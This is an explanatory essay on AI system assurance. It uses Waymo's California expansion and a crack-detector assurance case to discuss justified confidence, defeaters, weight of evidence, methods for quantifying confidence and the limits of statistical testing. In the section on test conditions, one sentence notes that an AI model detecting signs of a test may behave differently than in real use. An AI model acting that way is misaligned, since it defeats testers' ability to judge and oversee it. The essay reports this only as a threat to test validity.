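# Assurance of AI systems: what justifies confidence, and how far past performance carries over to new settings

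## What assurance means and where confidence can come from

Assurance is the branch of engineering concerned with what justifies an airline, a hospital or a regulator in believing that a system will do what its makers promise. It predates artificial intelligence (AI), but AI makes it harder. Engineers often cannot specify in advance what an AI system should do in every situation, and once a system works in one setting, its owners usually want to use it in others where it has not been tried.

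In 2026, California had to decide whether to allow a move of that kind. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, already carried paying passengers in parts of the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It wanted to expand to much more of the state, including Sacramento and San Diego (CBS News, *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*, 2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and in November 2025 it approved the larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge fares for the rides.

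San Diego's public transport agency protested to the commission, arguing that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks and citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. The commission's staff asked Waymo for more detail on how it protects riders during major disruptions, received it, and approved the expansion on 14 August 2026. In their letter, CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), they found that Waymo had complied with the commission's requirements and that its passenger safety plan was complete. They wrote that whether the cars can drive safely on public roads was a matter for the DMV. The letter therefore permits the expansion but doesn't give reasons to believe that the cars will be safe in San Diego. Assurance is the name for such reasons.

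### The definition and its parts

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1:2025), the standard vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved".

In ISO's definition of assurance, a *claim* is a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within certain limits, for a stated time and under stated conditions, with a limit on the uncertainty as well. An example, with invented figures, is that during their first two years in San Diego (duration), on roads without widespread snow or ice (conditions), Waymo's cars will have fewer than one serious-injury crash per ten million miles (property and limit), with a probability of at least 95 per cent (uncertainty). "Waymo's cars are safe" is too vague to qualify. The same statement about San Francisco would be a different claim, which could be true even if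 the one about San Diego were false. The tense matters too, because a good record in San Francisco bears directly on what "has been" achieved there, while a permit for San Diego depends on what "will be" achieved.

*Grounds* are what an assessor can inspect. ISO lists the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits as examples of evidence, and asks for an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers usually set out the evidence and the argument in a document called an assurance case.

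Other bodies define assurance slightly differently. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for people who work on the safety of robots and autonomous systems, defines it as "justified confidence in a property". York therefore uses the word for the assessor's confidence, while ISO uses it for the grounds that produced that confidence. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it does when two assessors disagree, because they can examine the grounds together, whereas one person's confidence is of little use to another without the reasons for it.

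The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of Britain's defence ministry, defines assurance more loosely than either. Its *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes assurance as providing a "compelling case for the trustworthiness of the system or the algorithm". But a case can be compelling for bad reasons, and "trustworthiness" does not specify a property, time or place. Dstl's practical advice makes up for much of this. It tells assessors to record the intended operating environment and to try to make the system misbehave, and adds that if they find no negative evidence at all, they probably have not looked hard enough.

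That leaves *justified confidence*. In *Building Confidence* (2025), Haugen, who works for the Norwegian certification company DNV, distinguishes two kinds of confidence. One is statistical, an interval within which a value probably lies. The other is a feeling, which grows when information is coherent and easy to take in, even if it is false. Haugen accepts both kinds in assurance, provided that the statistics rest on robust data and a sound argument supports the judgement. Robust data are often unavailable, because new technology has little history and the worst events are rare. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets a stricter standard for justification, indefeasibility, which means roughly that no remaining doubt could overturn the belief.

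Some systems need stronger grounds for confidence than others. ISO ties the strength required to how heavily people depend on the system. Dstl ties it to risk and exposure, so a handful of machines used for a few days need less assurance than thousands in service for years. Dstl says that how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk is "as yet, an unanswered question".

### Guarantee, compliance and trust

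Assurance is easily confused with a guarantee. Dstl uses "ensurance" for a promise that something is so, and says that assurance involves no such promise about safety or anything else. A serious crash can still happen even when an assessor has excellent grounds for thinking it unlikely.

Compliance means that someone has met a set of requirements. The California letter's finding about Waymo's passenger plan, for example, would stand whether the cars drove well or badly in San Diego. Compliance can still justify confidence when the requirements reflect knowledge gained from experience. Haugen points out that engineers often stop asking for reasons once a system meets an international standard, because such a standard should reflect good industry practice. He argues that for AI this may be too early to stop. If an industry has no settled practice yet, a standard cannot be based on proven methods,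 and the assessor may have to ask why meeting it should make the system safe.

A rule can also require a company to produce grounds for confidence. California's new driverless-vehicle regulations, described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), do this in part. The law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that cars must now accumulate at least 100,000 miles before driverless commercial service, and that changing a permit brings further requirements for mileage and a safety case, which is an assurance case whose claim is about safety. The DMV approved Waymo's larger area five months before announcing these rules. A company can comply with them by submitting a safety case, but someone still has to judge whether the case is convincing.

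Trust, as Haugen uses the word, concerns the intentions of a responsible person or organisation, who earns it over time by behaving ethically. Confidence concerns capability, which a maker can demonstrate. Ordinary speech doesn't separate the two, and neither does Dstl when it calls algorithms "trustworthy", but the distinction is useful when judging a company with a good record. Years of prompt incident reports may give a city reason to trust Waymo's management, but they provide very little evidence of how its cars will behave at a trolley crossing.

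### Unjustified confidence and justified error

People can be very confident on little evidence. A passenger who has taken fifty uneventful rides will probably feel sure of the car, but fifty rides are very unlikely to reveal a fault that causes one serious crash in several million miles. Assessors can make the same mistake, and when they do, they are right only by luck. Haugen mentions confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, and the tendency to fill gaps in one's information until the story seems complete.

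Confidence can also be justified when the claim is false. Suppose a careful team tests a car at thousands of junctions and draws the conclusion any competent person would draw, but then the city loses power in a way nobody had thought to include in the tests. The team had justified confidence in a false claim. Haugen says bluntly that good reasoning does not guarantee truth. ISO's definition of an assurance case fits this situation a little awkwardly because it requires a *sound* argument, one that is valid and has only true premises. Strictly, a document with one false premise that nobody could have detected would never have been an assurance case. In practice, assessors can only ask for premises they have good reason to believe.

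Haugen uses "assurance risk" to mean the danger of making a wrong decision based on weak knowledge, which includes both rejecting true claims and accepting false ones. Dstl likewise says that without enough assurance, people may use a system while it is still unsafe, or wait too long and lose the benefit.

These errors arise from two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from chance. No amount of study will tell us whether a lorry will shed its load in front of a particular car tomorrow, though a better design or a lower speed can make the result less serious. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from ignorance. Whether the software can cope with a junction where the traffic lights are out is already a fact, and someone could find out. University of York researchers call a specific gap in knowledge like this an assurance deficit.

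York's glossary makes a related distinction between random and systematic failures. Random failures mostly have physical causes, such as a worn part, and statistics describe them well. Systematic failures come from flaws in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance, and ISO adds that they occur consistently under particular conditions. Software failures are nearly all systematic, but they can look random because the conditions that trigger them occur irregularly. A flaw that needs both a dark signal and an approaching trolley might stay hidden behind a clean record for years in one city and appear within a month in another.

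### Four sources of confidence

Grounds for confidence can be conveniently sorted into evidence, knowledge, experience and skill, though other divisions are possible. Dstl, for example, distinguishes assurance based on the process that built a system from assurance based on examining the product.

*Evidence*, in the narrow sense used here, is what people learn by deliberately testing or inspecting the system. (ISO's definition is wider and would include much of the rest.) For example, engineers might switch off the signals at a junction and watch whether the car yields correctly. Testers choose the conditions, so they can create a rare danger instead of waiting for one. But the results may not apply widely. Writing about computing hardware, Dstl warns that testing mostly gives confidence in one specific combination of algorithm, data and hardware, and that engineers need to test again each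 time any of them changes. On that view, results from Waymo's older Jaguar cars may not carry over to the Ojai, even on streets where the Jaguars have driven extensively.

*Knowledge* is an understanding of why the design works. Waymo designs its cars to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, typically a safe stop, when they meet circumstances outside their limits. Someone who understands this mechanism has a reason to expect safety in situations that no test has covered. But that reason depends on the assumption that the car stops somewhere harmless. Dstl observes that a stationary vehicle is safe in a parking space but may not be safe in the middle lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. San Diego's transport agency had a similar worry about cars stopping on its trolley tracks. Engineers also have less of this knowledge about AI than about ordinary software, where they can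 trace a requirement to the code that meets it. In a learned system, the training data define much of the requirement, but imprecisely.

*Experience* is what people have observed in real use. It includes a system's service record, which is everything known about how it has behaved in operation, including its failures. When the DMV approved the larger area in late 2025, CBS News reported Waymo's figure of more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. That many rides expose a system to events no test designer would have imagined, although a count of rides alone is not enough to tell how many ended badly. Experience also includes an engineer's years with similar machines and a supplier's history with earlier products, though Dstl gives the supplier's history only limited weight.

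*Skill* is the competence that builders, assessors and operators have shown. It mostly affects how much confidence the other grounds justify. For example, a clean test result is weak evidence if the testing team does not know where to look for trouble. Haugen holds that any sound argument requires adequately skilled people, and he doubts that a checklist with a total score could replace them. He concludes that, for new and complex systems, judging whether a claim is true depends on experts in the relevant disciplines. The skill of operators also matters. Waymo's passenger plan covers support agents who can arrange a replacement ride and a team that manages incidents, and riders' safety during an outage may depend on how well these people do their work.

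### The setting in which people gained their confidence

All four grounds for confidence are tied to particular settings. Engineers ran the test on certain roads, the design rests on assumptions about traffic, the cars built their record in certain cities, and the experts gained their experience with certain machines. Using any of this elsewhere requires extrapolation, an inference from how a system performed in one setting to how it will perform in another. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) takes the strict view that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so no one can assure a system once and for all. The difficulty arises even before a system moves to a new city. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) lists the step from simulation or trials to real use among the new challenges for driverless cars.

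Waymo writes in its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) that experience has shown its technology to be "highly transferable to new environments", and that it completes a validation process in every new area before it runs cars there without drivers. The validation process is more reassuring than the claim about experience because it treats transfer as something to check.

Engineers need three terms to describe what changes between one setting and another. A *deployment context* is the place, users, tasks, equipment and conditions in which people use a system. Haugen models a system's behaviour as the joint result of its composition, structure, mechanisms and environment. On that model, moving a car to a new city changes one of the four factors that determine its behaviour, even if its software stays the same.

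An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. California's rules mention geographic area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. Waymo's domain covers all road types that a taxi can reach, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The only stated weather exclusion for driverless operation is widespread snow or ice on the road. Apart from the geographic area, the description is the same as the one the DMV approved in March 2025. Because the domain describes the conditions the cars are intended to handle, the claim that they do handle them needs separate justification.

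An *operational profile* is how often each kind of situation occurs in a deployment context. Two cities can lie inside the same domain and have very different profiles, and the overall failure rate depends on the profile. If a share *pᵢ* of all miles falls in situation *i*, and the system fails there at a rate *fᵢ* per mile, the overall rate is

*r* = *p₁f₁* + *p₂f₂* + … + *pₙfₙ*

A hypothetical car crashes once per million miles in clear air and a hundred times per million miles in dense fog. In a city where 0.1 per cent of miles are foggy, it has about 1.1 crashes per million miles (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100). In a city where 2 per cent are foggy, it has about 3.0. The crash rate almost triples, although the car has not changed and both cities are within its design domain. An assessor could predict the second city's rate from the first city's record only by knowing the separate rates for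 clear air and fog, not just the total. The record would still provide no rate for situations that never arose in the first city.

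## When evidence and argument justify confidence

To check a structure for cracks, an owner can send an expert to examine it close up or use software to search photographs of it. Before relying on the software, the owner needs grounds to believe that it finds cracks as well as the expert does. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) built a small assurance case for a machine-learning crack detector of this kind.

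### An assurance case for a crack detector

The top claim in the case is that the tool detects cracks in two-dimensional images as well as experts who inspect the structure in person. Nobody has direct evidence for this, because the tool works from photographs while the experts examine the structure itself. However, developers can give both the same photographs and compare their hit rates, the share of the cracks that each finds. Hafver and colleagues therefore replace the top claim with a sub-claim that the tool's hit rate on a set of test photographs is on a par with the experts'. The evidence for the sub-claim is the test result, which they assume, for the sake of the example, is clear, statistically valid and produced by trustworthy people.

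The step from the sub-claim to the top claim needs its own justification, which engineers call a side-claim. Here the side-claim is that experts' performance on photographs represents their performance on site. This depends partly on the test photographs resembling those collected in real inspections, which Hafver and colleagues again suppose is well established. It also depends on the photographs covering at least as much of the structure as the experts would have examined close up. Hafver and colleagues are comfortable assuming this because the operator can check and control the coverage.

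Hafver and colleagues then raise a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt the case. Experts might find more cracks on site than in photographs, because on site they can change the viewing angle or wipe away dirt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a structure has 100 cracks, of which experts find 90 on site but only 70 in photographs, and that the tool also finds 70. The tool would match the experts in the test, but an owner who replaced on-site experts with the tool would miss 20 more cracks. A larger test of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the experts would still be looking at photographs. Until someone compares what experts find on site with what they find in photographs, Hafver and colleagues rate the top claim as uncertain, however good the test result is.

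The developers could also make the weaker claim that the tool matches experts who look at the same photographs. The test supports that claim, but the claim is less useful to the owner. A reviewer could still object that a hit rate ignores false alarms, since a tool that marked a crack everywhere would have a perfect hit rate.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, distinguish three kinds of defeater by the part of the case they attack. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim itself. An example would be a list of cracks that experts found and the tool missed. An *undermining* defeater makes a premise false. If the developers had trained the tool on some of the test photographs, for example, the measured hit rate would be too high. An *undercutting* defeater leaves the premises intact, but they no longer support the claim. This happens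 if experts do better on site.

### Deductive steps and the search for doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, Assurance 2.0, sets stricter rules for such arguments. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they want every step to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims and the side-claim are true, the claim above them must be true too. Engineers have often accepted steps in which the sub-claims only strongly suggest the claim above them, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such a step is either fallacious or missing a sub-claim, and that people may overlook a safety flaw as a result.

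For example, the argument "we have eliminated hazard A and hazard B, so the system is safe" is not deductive. It becomes deductive if we add a side-claim that A and B are the only hazards and that the team considered them in combination as well as separately. The side-claim may still be false, but writing it down lets reviewers see what to challenge and developers see what to support, perhaps with evidence that a diligent team used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis.

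The framework allows developers only five kinds of step: making a vague claim more precise, substituting one claim for another, splitting a claim into parts, calculating one value from others, and connecting a claim to evidence. Most of the difficulty in the crack detector's case comes from substituting a claim about photographs for one about on-site inspection.

Deductive form doesn't make the conclusion certain, because the premises are still only plausible. Goodenough and colleagues instead place the uncertainty in the inference. They treat an assurance argument as having the form "if this evidence, then usually this claim, unless R, S or T", and hold that nobody can ever complete the list of exceptions. A careful team would write down the same doubt about photographs under either approach, but the two approaches differ in how they treat doubts that nobody has thought of. Goodenough and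 colleagues allow for these in the inference, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby need a side-claim that nothing is missing, which is often the hardest claim to support.

Assurance 2.0 therefore depends on an active search for defeaters. Anyone reviewing the case can attach one, and the claim it affects then counts as unsupported until someone investigates. If the defeater is true, the developers change the system or the argument. If it is false, they record why, so that later reviewers with the same question can find the answer. If it is true but trivial, they can accept it as a residual doubt, provided they also consider the combined effect of such doubts, since ten minor ones may be tolerable when a hundred are not. *Assurance 2.0* also suggests asking a different team to build a countercase, an argument that the claim is false. This team has an easier job than the first because it needs only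 one strong defeater.

Engineers often keep poor records of this work. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including who raised it, why it was dismissed and under what operating conditions it applies. In one example, unexpected turbulence at higher altitude could defeat the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. An operator might answer that its drones never fly that high. That answer holds only for operators who stay below that altitude, so a record that left out the altitude would be misleading. Gohar and colleagues have tried their cards on only two case studies.

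Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion for ending the search for doubts is *indefeasibility*. Developers and assessors may stop when they have considered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. They may leave a doubt unresolved if they have identified it and have good reason to think it doesn't matter.

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this is very demanding. It also has a weakness that no amount of rigour removes, which is that people judge whether any doubts remain using the same knowledge that they used to look for them. A team that had never thought about on-site inspection could honestly declare the crack detector's case indefeasible. Independent reviewers help, and so does a list of places to look. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, offers one in the form of four claims that any system's assurance has to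 establish:

1. What the requirements ask for is what the customer actually wants.
2. The team's assumptions about the world are accurate.
3. A system built to the specification would meet the requirements, provided the assumptions hold.
4. The finished system does what the specification says, again provided the assumptions hold.

The crack detector's problem concerns what the customer wants, which is to have the cracks found, but the developers have tested whether the tool finds them in photographs. Checking the code more carefully would strengthen only the fourth claim.

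### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A passed test sounds like good news, but how good it is depends on whether a bad system would have passed too. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a measure of this while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for assurance. If *C* is the claim, ¬*C* its negation and *E* the evidence, the weight of the evidence is

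*W* = log [ *P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | ¬*C*) ]

where *P*(*E* | *C*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. A positive weight supports the claim, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means that the evidence is irrelevant.

Suppose that good crack detectors pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time and bad ones pass it 50 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. If bad detectors passed only 5 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 19. To find the effect on an assessor's confidence, multiply the odds that the tool is good by the ratio:

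| Bad tools that pass | Ratio | Weight (log base 10) | Confidence after a pass, starting from 50% | Confidence after a pass, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.28 | 66% | 17% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.28 | 95% | 68% |

Good tools pass both tests equally often, so an assessor who asked only whether a good tool would pass could not tell the tests apart. Weight and confidence also differ, as the last column shows. Even after a tool passes the harder test, a sceptical assessor still sees about one chance in three that it is bad. Conversely, an assessor may be very confident after a test only because they were very confident before it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the weight to decide whether evidence is worth having, and the resulting probability to express confidence in the claim.

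The measure also explains why repeating a test soon stops helping. A tool that has passed one test on sharp daylight photographs will probably pass another, whether or not it works in poor light. The second pass is nearly as likely for a bad tool as for a good one, so its ratio is close to 1 and its weight is close to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even given what the assessor already knows. For the crack detector, a comparison with on-site inspection would be far more useful than another thousand photographs.

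Sometimes the measure shows that the evidence needs a better description. *Assurance 2.0* gives the example of a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way, so the report barely distinguishes good systems from bad. The useful evidence is that the system passed N tests in succession, without a failure. In another example, engineers had validated a test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is correct, on the previous version of a system, but some requirements had since changed. Without more information, the old validation had zero weight as evidence that the oracle was sound for the changed requirements.

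Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what evidence measures from what people want to conclude from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and found more per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the count missed aircraft hit badly in the engines because they had not come back. The count accurately measured damage among surviving aircraft, but the air force wanted to know how damage affected survival.

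The measure's weak point is the source of its probabilities. Nobody has a large collection of bad crack detectors to try a test on, so *P*(*E* | ¬*C*) is usually an expert's guess. In most cases, *Assurance 2.0* recommends rough estimates, such as low, medium and high, over numerical ones. Even a rough estimate forces the assessor to ask how a bad system would have done.

### Where the reasons stop

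Every answer in an assurance case raises another question. If the reason to believe the crack detector's hit rate is that experts labelled the photographs, there must also be a reason to believe the labels. If that reason is the experts' good record, the next question is how anyone knows their record is good. Haugen describes two ways philosophers have proposed to end such a chain.

*Foundationalism* ends the chain of justification at propositions that need no further support. An engineer might cut open a sample of the structure and measure the crack directly, and few people would ask for more. In *coherentism*, beliefs instead justify one another by fitting together, as when the labels, the maintenance records and the tool's output all agree. The usual objection is that this can be circular. If maintenance staff wrote their records from the same photographs, the agreement adds very little.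 Haugen recommends combining the two by checking that the propositions cohere and stopping at something self-evident. He accepts that some uncertainty remains when people dispute whether they have reached such a point or find it too expensive to go on.

Even the developers of a neural network may be unable to explain why it marked one line as a crack and another as a shadow. The philosopher Juan Durán and his co-authors argue that belief in its output can still be justified. Their *computational reliabilism* applies an older idea, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. On this view, signs of an algorithm's reliability can justify trusting it without transparency. These signs include validation, robustness checks, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts in the field.

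Bloomfield and Rushby start from nearly the opposite position, that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its designers have dealt with them. They are writing mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, where such understanding is feasible. It mostly isn't feasible for neural networks, so anyone assuring one has to depend at least partly on reliability.

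A process is reliable only under certain conditions. A crack detector might be right 95 per cent of the time on dry concrete and 60 per cent of the time on wet concrete. Whether a belief based on its output is justified then depends on whether "the process" means the detector in general or the detector on wet concrete. Someone who knew only its success rate on dry concrete would have no warning of the drop in accuracy, though a person who understood how the detector recognised cracks might foresee it.

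### Counting doubts and rating knowledge

If experts can't supply trustworthy probabilities, they might instead use the *Baconian probability* that Goodenough and colleagues propose. It is named after Francis Bacon, who held that confidence in a hypothesis grows as people eliminate reasons to doubt it. The team counts how many of these reasons, called defeaters, it has identified and how many of those it has eliminated. If the crack detector's developers had listed four doubts and resolved all but the one about on-site inspection, their confidence would be three out of four.

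An advantage of this count is that each increase corresponds to work that someone can inspect. But it treats all doubts alike, even though the one remaining doubt about the crack detector is enough to defeat the claim. It can also make a less thorough team look better. A team that resolves all three of the doubts it thought of scores higher than a team that resolves twenty-eight of thirty, though the second team probably knows more about its system.

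Hafver and colleagues instead rate the *strength of knowledge* behind each claim at the bottom of the argument. They call knowledge strong only if it meets all of four conditions:

- The evidence points consistently one way, is large and representative enough, and includes the results of an active search for counter-evidence.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial, and people have looked for biases and hidden assumptions.
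- Its source is trustworthy and free of conflicts of interest, or another trusted party has verified it.
- The methods are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have found them appropriate.

If the knowledge is strong, the assessor marks the claim true or false. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, unless people can safely assume it because someone can control it. The assessor then combines these ratings using three-valued logic. Where a step depends on a justification, the upper claim takes the value of the argument below it if the justification is true, and is uncertain otherwise. An excellent test result therefore could not establish the crack detector's top claim.

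The rule differs from Bloomfield and Rushby's when a sub-claim is false. Suppose the tool does much worse than experts on the same photographs, and the photographs do represent on-site inspection. Under the rule of Hafver and colleagues, the top claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby would call it only unsupported, because the failure of one argument for a claim doesn't prove the claim wrong. The first rule suits steps like this one, where the sub-claim is a fair stand-in for the top claim, so its failure is evidence against the top claim. The second suits steps where the sub-claim is only one of several sufficient reasons, since the top claim could still be true for another reason.

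Three-valued logic gives a case with one uncertain item the same verdict as a case with twenty. Hafver and colleagues accept this limitation because they think that nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties, and that the verdict should prompt the assessor to refine it. They have not yet tried the method on real cases.

### Whether to put a number on confidence

Many researchers have wanted something finer, and have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a top claim from confidence in the evidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of these methods for NASA. Where they could, they reproduced the inventors' own worked examples and then changed the inputs to see whether the output still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. For two of the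 others they had no worked example to reproduce, and for the last they found the example unsuitable. (Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all twelve methods had failed, which overstates the finding.)

One of the failures concerned an argument that a system was safe because its engineers had dealt with 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard very bad, cutting its rating from 0.80 to 0.05. The rating for overall safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because good evidence about other hazards masked the problem. When they then relabelled nineteen of the well-handled hazards as a single hazard, the overall rating fell to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

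In another method, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety fell only from 90 per cent to 86 per cent.

These examples show that the methods can fail, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use. Graydon and Holloway reply that the inventors must show that their methods work, and Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that they do. One group had run an experiment with 31 master's students. When the same student assessed the same argument twice, the answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on a five-point scale. Another group had surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate, but their opinion is weak evidence that it would.

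Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, argue that most of the failures occur because the methods use one calculation both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. They would calculate confidence only for arguments that people have already judged sound. Under this approach, an assessor who distrusted the hazard list would reject the argument before any calculation began.

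They also changed how they calculate confidence. Their earlier method multiplied the confidence in all the sub-claims, so twenty sub-claims at 95 per cent each would give only 36 per cent confidence in the main claim, and deleting part of the argument could raise the result. They no longer recommend it for general use, though it remains right in some cases. In the new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. If the sub-claims cover separate hazards, the assessor averages the confidence in them, weighted by how much of the risk each hazard carries. If they are independent ways of checking the same thing, the assessor multiplies the doubts. For example, suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90 per cent confident from static analysis, which examines code without running it. Multiplying the doubts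 of 5 and 10 per cent gives 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent.

The reply deals well with the extreme examples but is less convincing when an assessor has 60 per cent confidence in a sub-claim, because competent people could disagree about whether to call it true and let the calculation go ahead. The new arithmetic can also give odd results, such as lower confidence after favourable evidence is added. In the example of the program, testing alone gave 95 per cent confidence. When static analysis is added, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the assessor is only 90 per cent confident that the two are independent, and they multiply again, which brings the total down to about 90 per cent. Their own more cautious formula, for evidence that may overlap completely, would have kept it at 95 per cent or more.

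In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the purpose of such figures is to compare arguments and find their weak parts, and that the absolute values mean little. They don't ask anyone to approve a system because of such a figure. They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

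The numbers are probably helpful for comparison, because an assessor who sees an odd result can investigate it. Using them to decide whether to put a system into service still lacks the support that Graydon and Holloway asked for. They wanted researchers to show that different assessors reach similar numbers for the same argument, that acceptable arguments for the same system give similar numbers, and that systems with higher numbers go on to have fewer accidents. New methods continue to appear. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes one that tracks belief, disbelief and uncertainty through a whole argument, and illustrates it with a single simple example.

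## Tests and trials before general use

A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system is needed only when something goes wrong, and then it has to work. If engineers simulate 3,000 emergencies and the system shuts the reactor down every time, they can estimate an upper limit on how often it fails, but they haven't shown that it will never fail.

### What a clean run of tests supports

If the system fails in one emergency with probability *p*, it gets through *n* independent emergencies with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, the system would get through all 3,000 with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 5 per cent. If *p* were higher, the probability would be lower still. So either *p* is below 1 in 1,000, or the engineers saw a result that had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening.

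For any number of clean trials, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the limit at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* < 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Limit on the failure probability | Approximation, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |

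The 95 per cent figure means that a system whose true failure probability is at or above the limit will pass by luck at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system meets the claim, which also depends on how likely the claim seemed before the tests.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the engineers would need roughly 4,700 trials to support the same claim. They would probably prefer to fix the fault and keep adding to the same count of trials, but the fix changes the system being tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure, which largely means starting the count again.

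### Conditions for using the bound

The 3/*n* bound depends on four conditions, and real tests often break at least one. One is that the trials are independent. Running one simulated emergency 3,000 times on a program that always responds identically counts as one trial.

The test cases also have to come from the operational profile, so that each kind of situation turns up about as often as it will in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from tests at another. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn that a company can build up impressive test mileage by driving "easy" miles. An AI model that detects signs of a test may also behave differently than it would in use, even if the testers choose their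 cases well.

For test results to remain valid, the system must stay the same. Koopman and Wagner list software changes during a test campaign among the threats to its validity, and they think repeating full-scale road testing before every update would cost too much. AI systems can also drift without an update. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Defense Department, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues mention degrading sensors, changing inputs and algorithms that continue to learn in service.

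Finally, the testers have to recognise failures. If they notice only half of them, 3,000 apparently clean trials support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. It is easy to tell whether a reactor has shut down, but a cancer missed by a system that reads mammograms may not be discovered for two years.

### Failures too rare to test for

Regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, translate this into a rate of about one failure in a billion hours. Under the 3/*n* bound, showing this rate by testing would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than three centuries.

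*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure if the target is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. With ten copies on test, the expected wait is 114,155 years. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. An observer who starts from a particular kind of complete ignorance and sees *t* hours without a failure should give the system a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of running another *s* hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, it must already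 have run for a billion without failing. An observer who starts with strong confidence in the system can end up much more confident, but most of that final confidence comes from what they believed before the tests.

Fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

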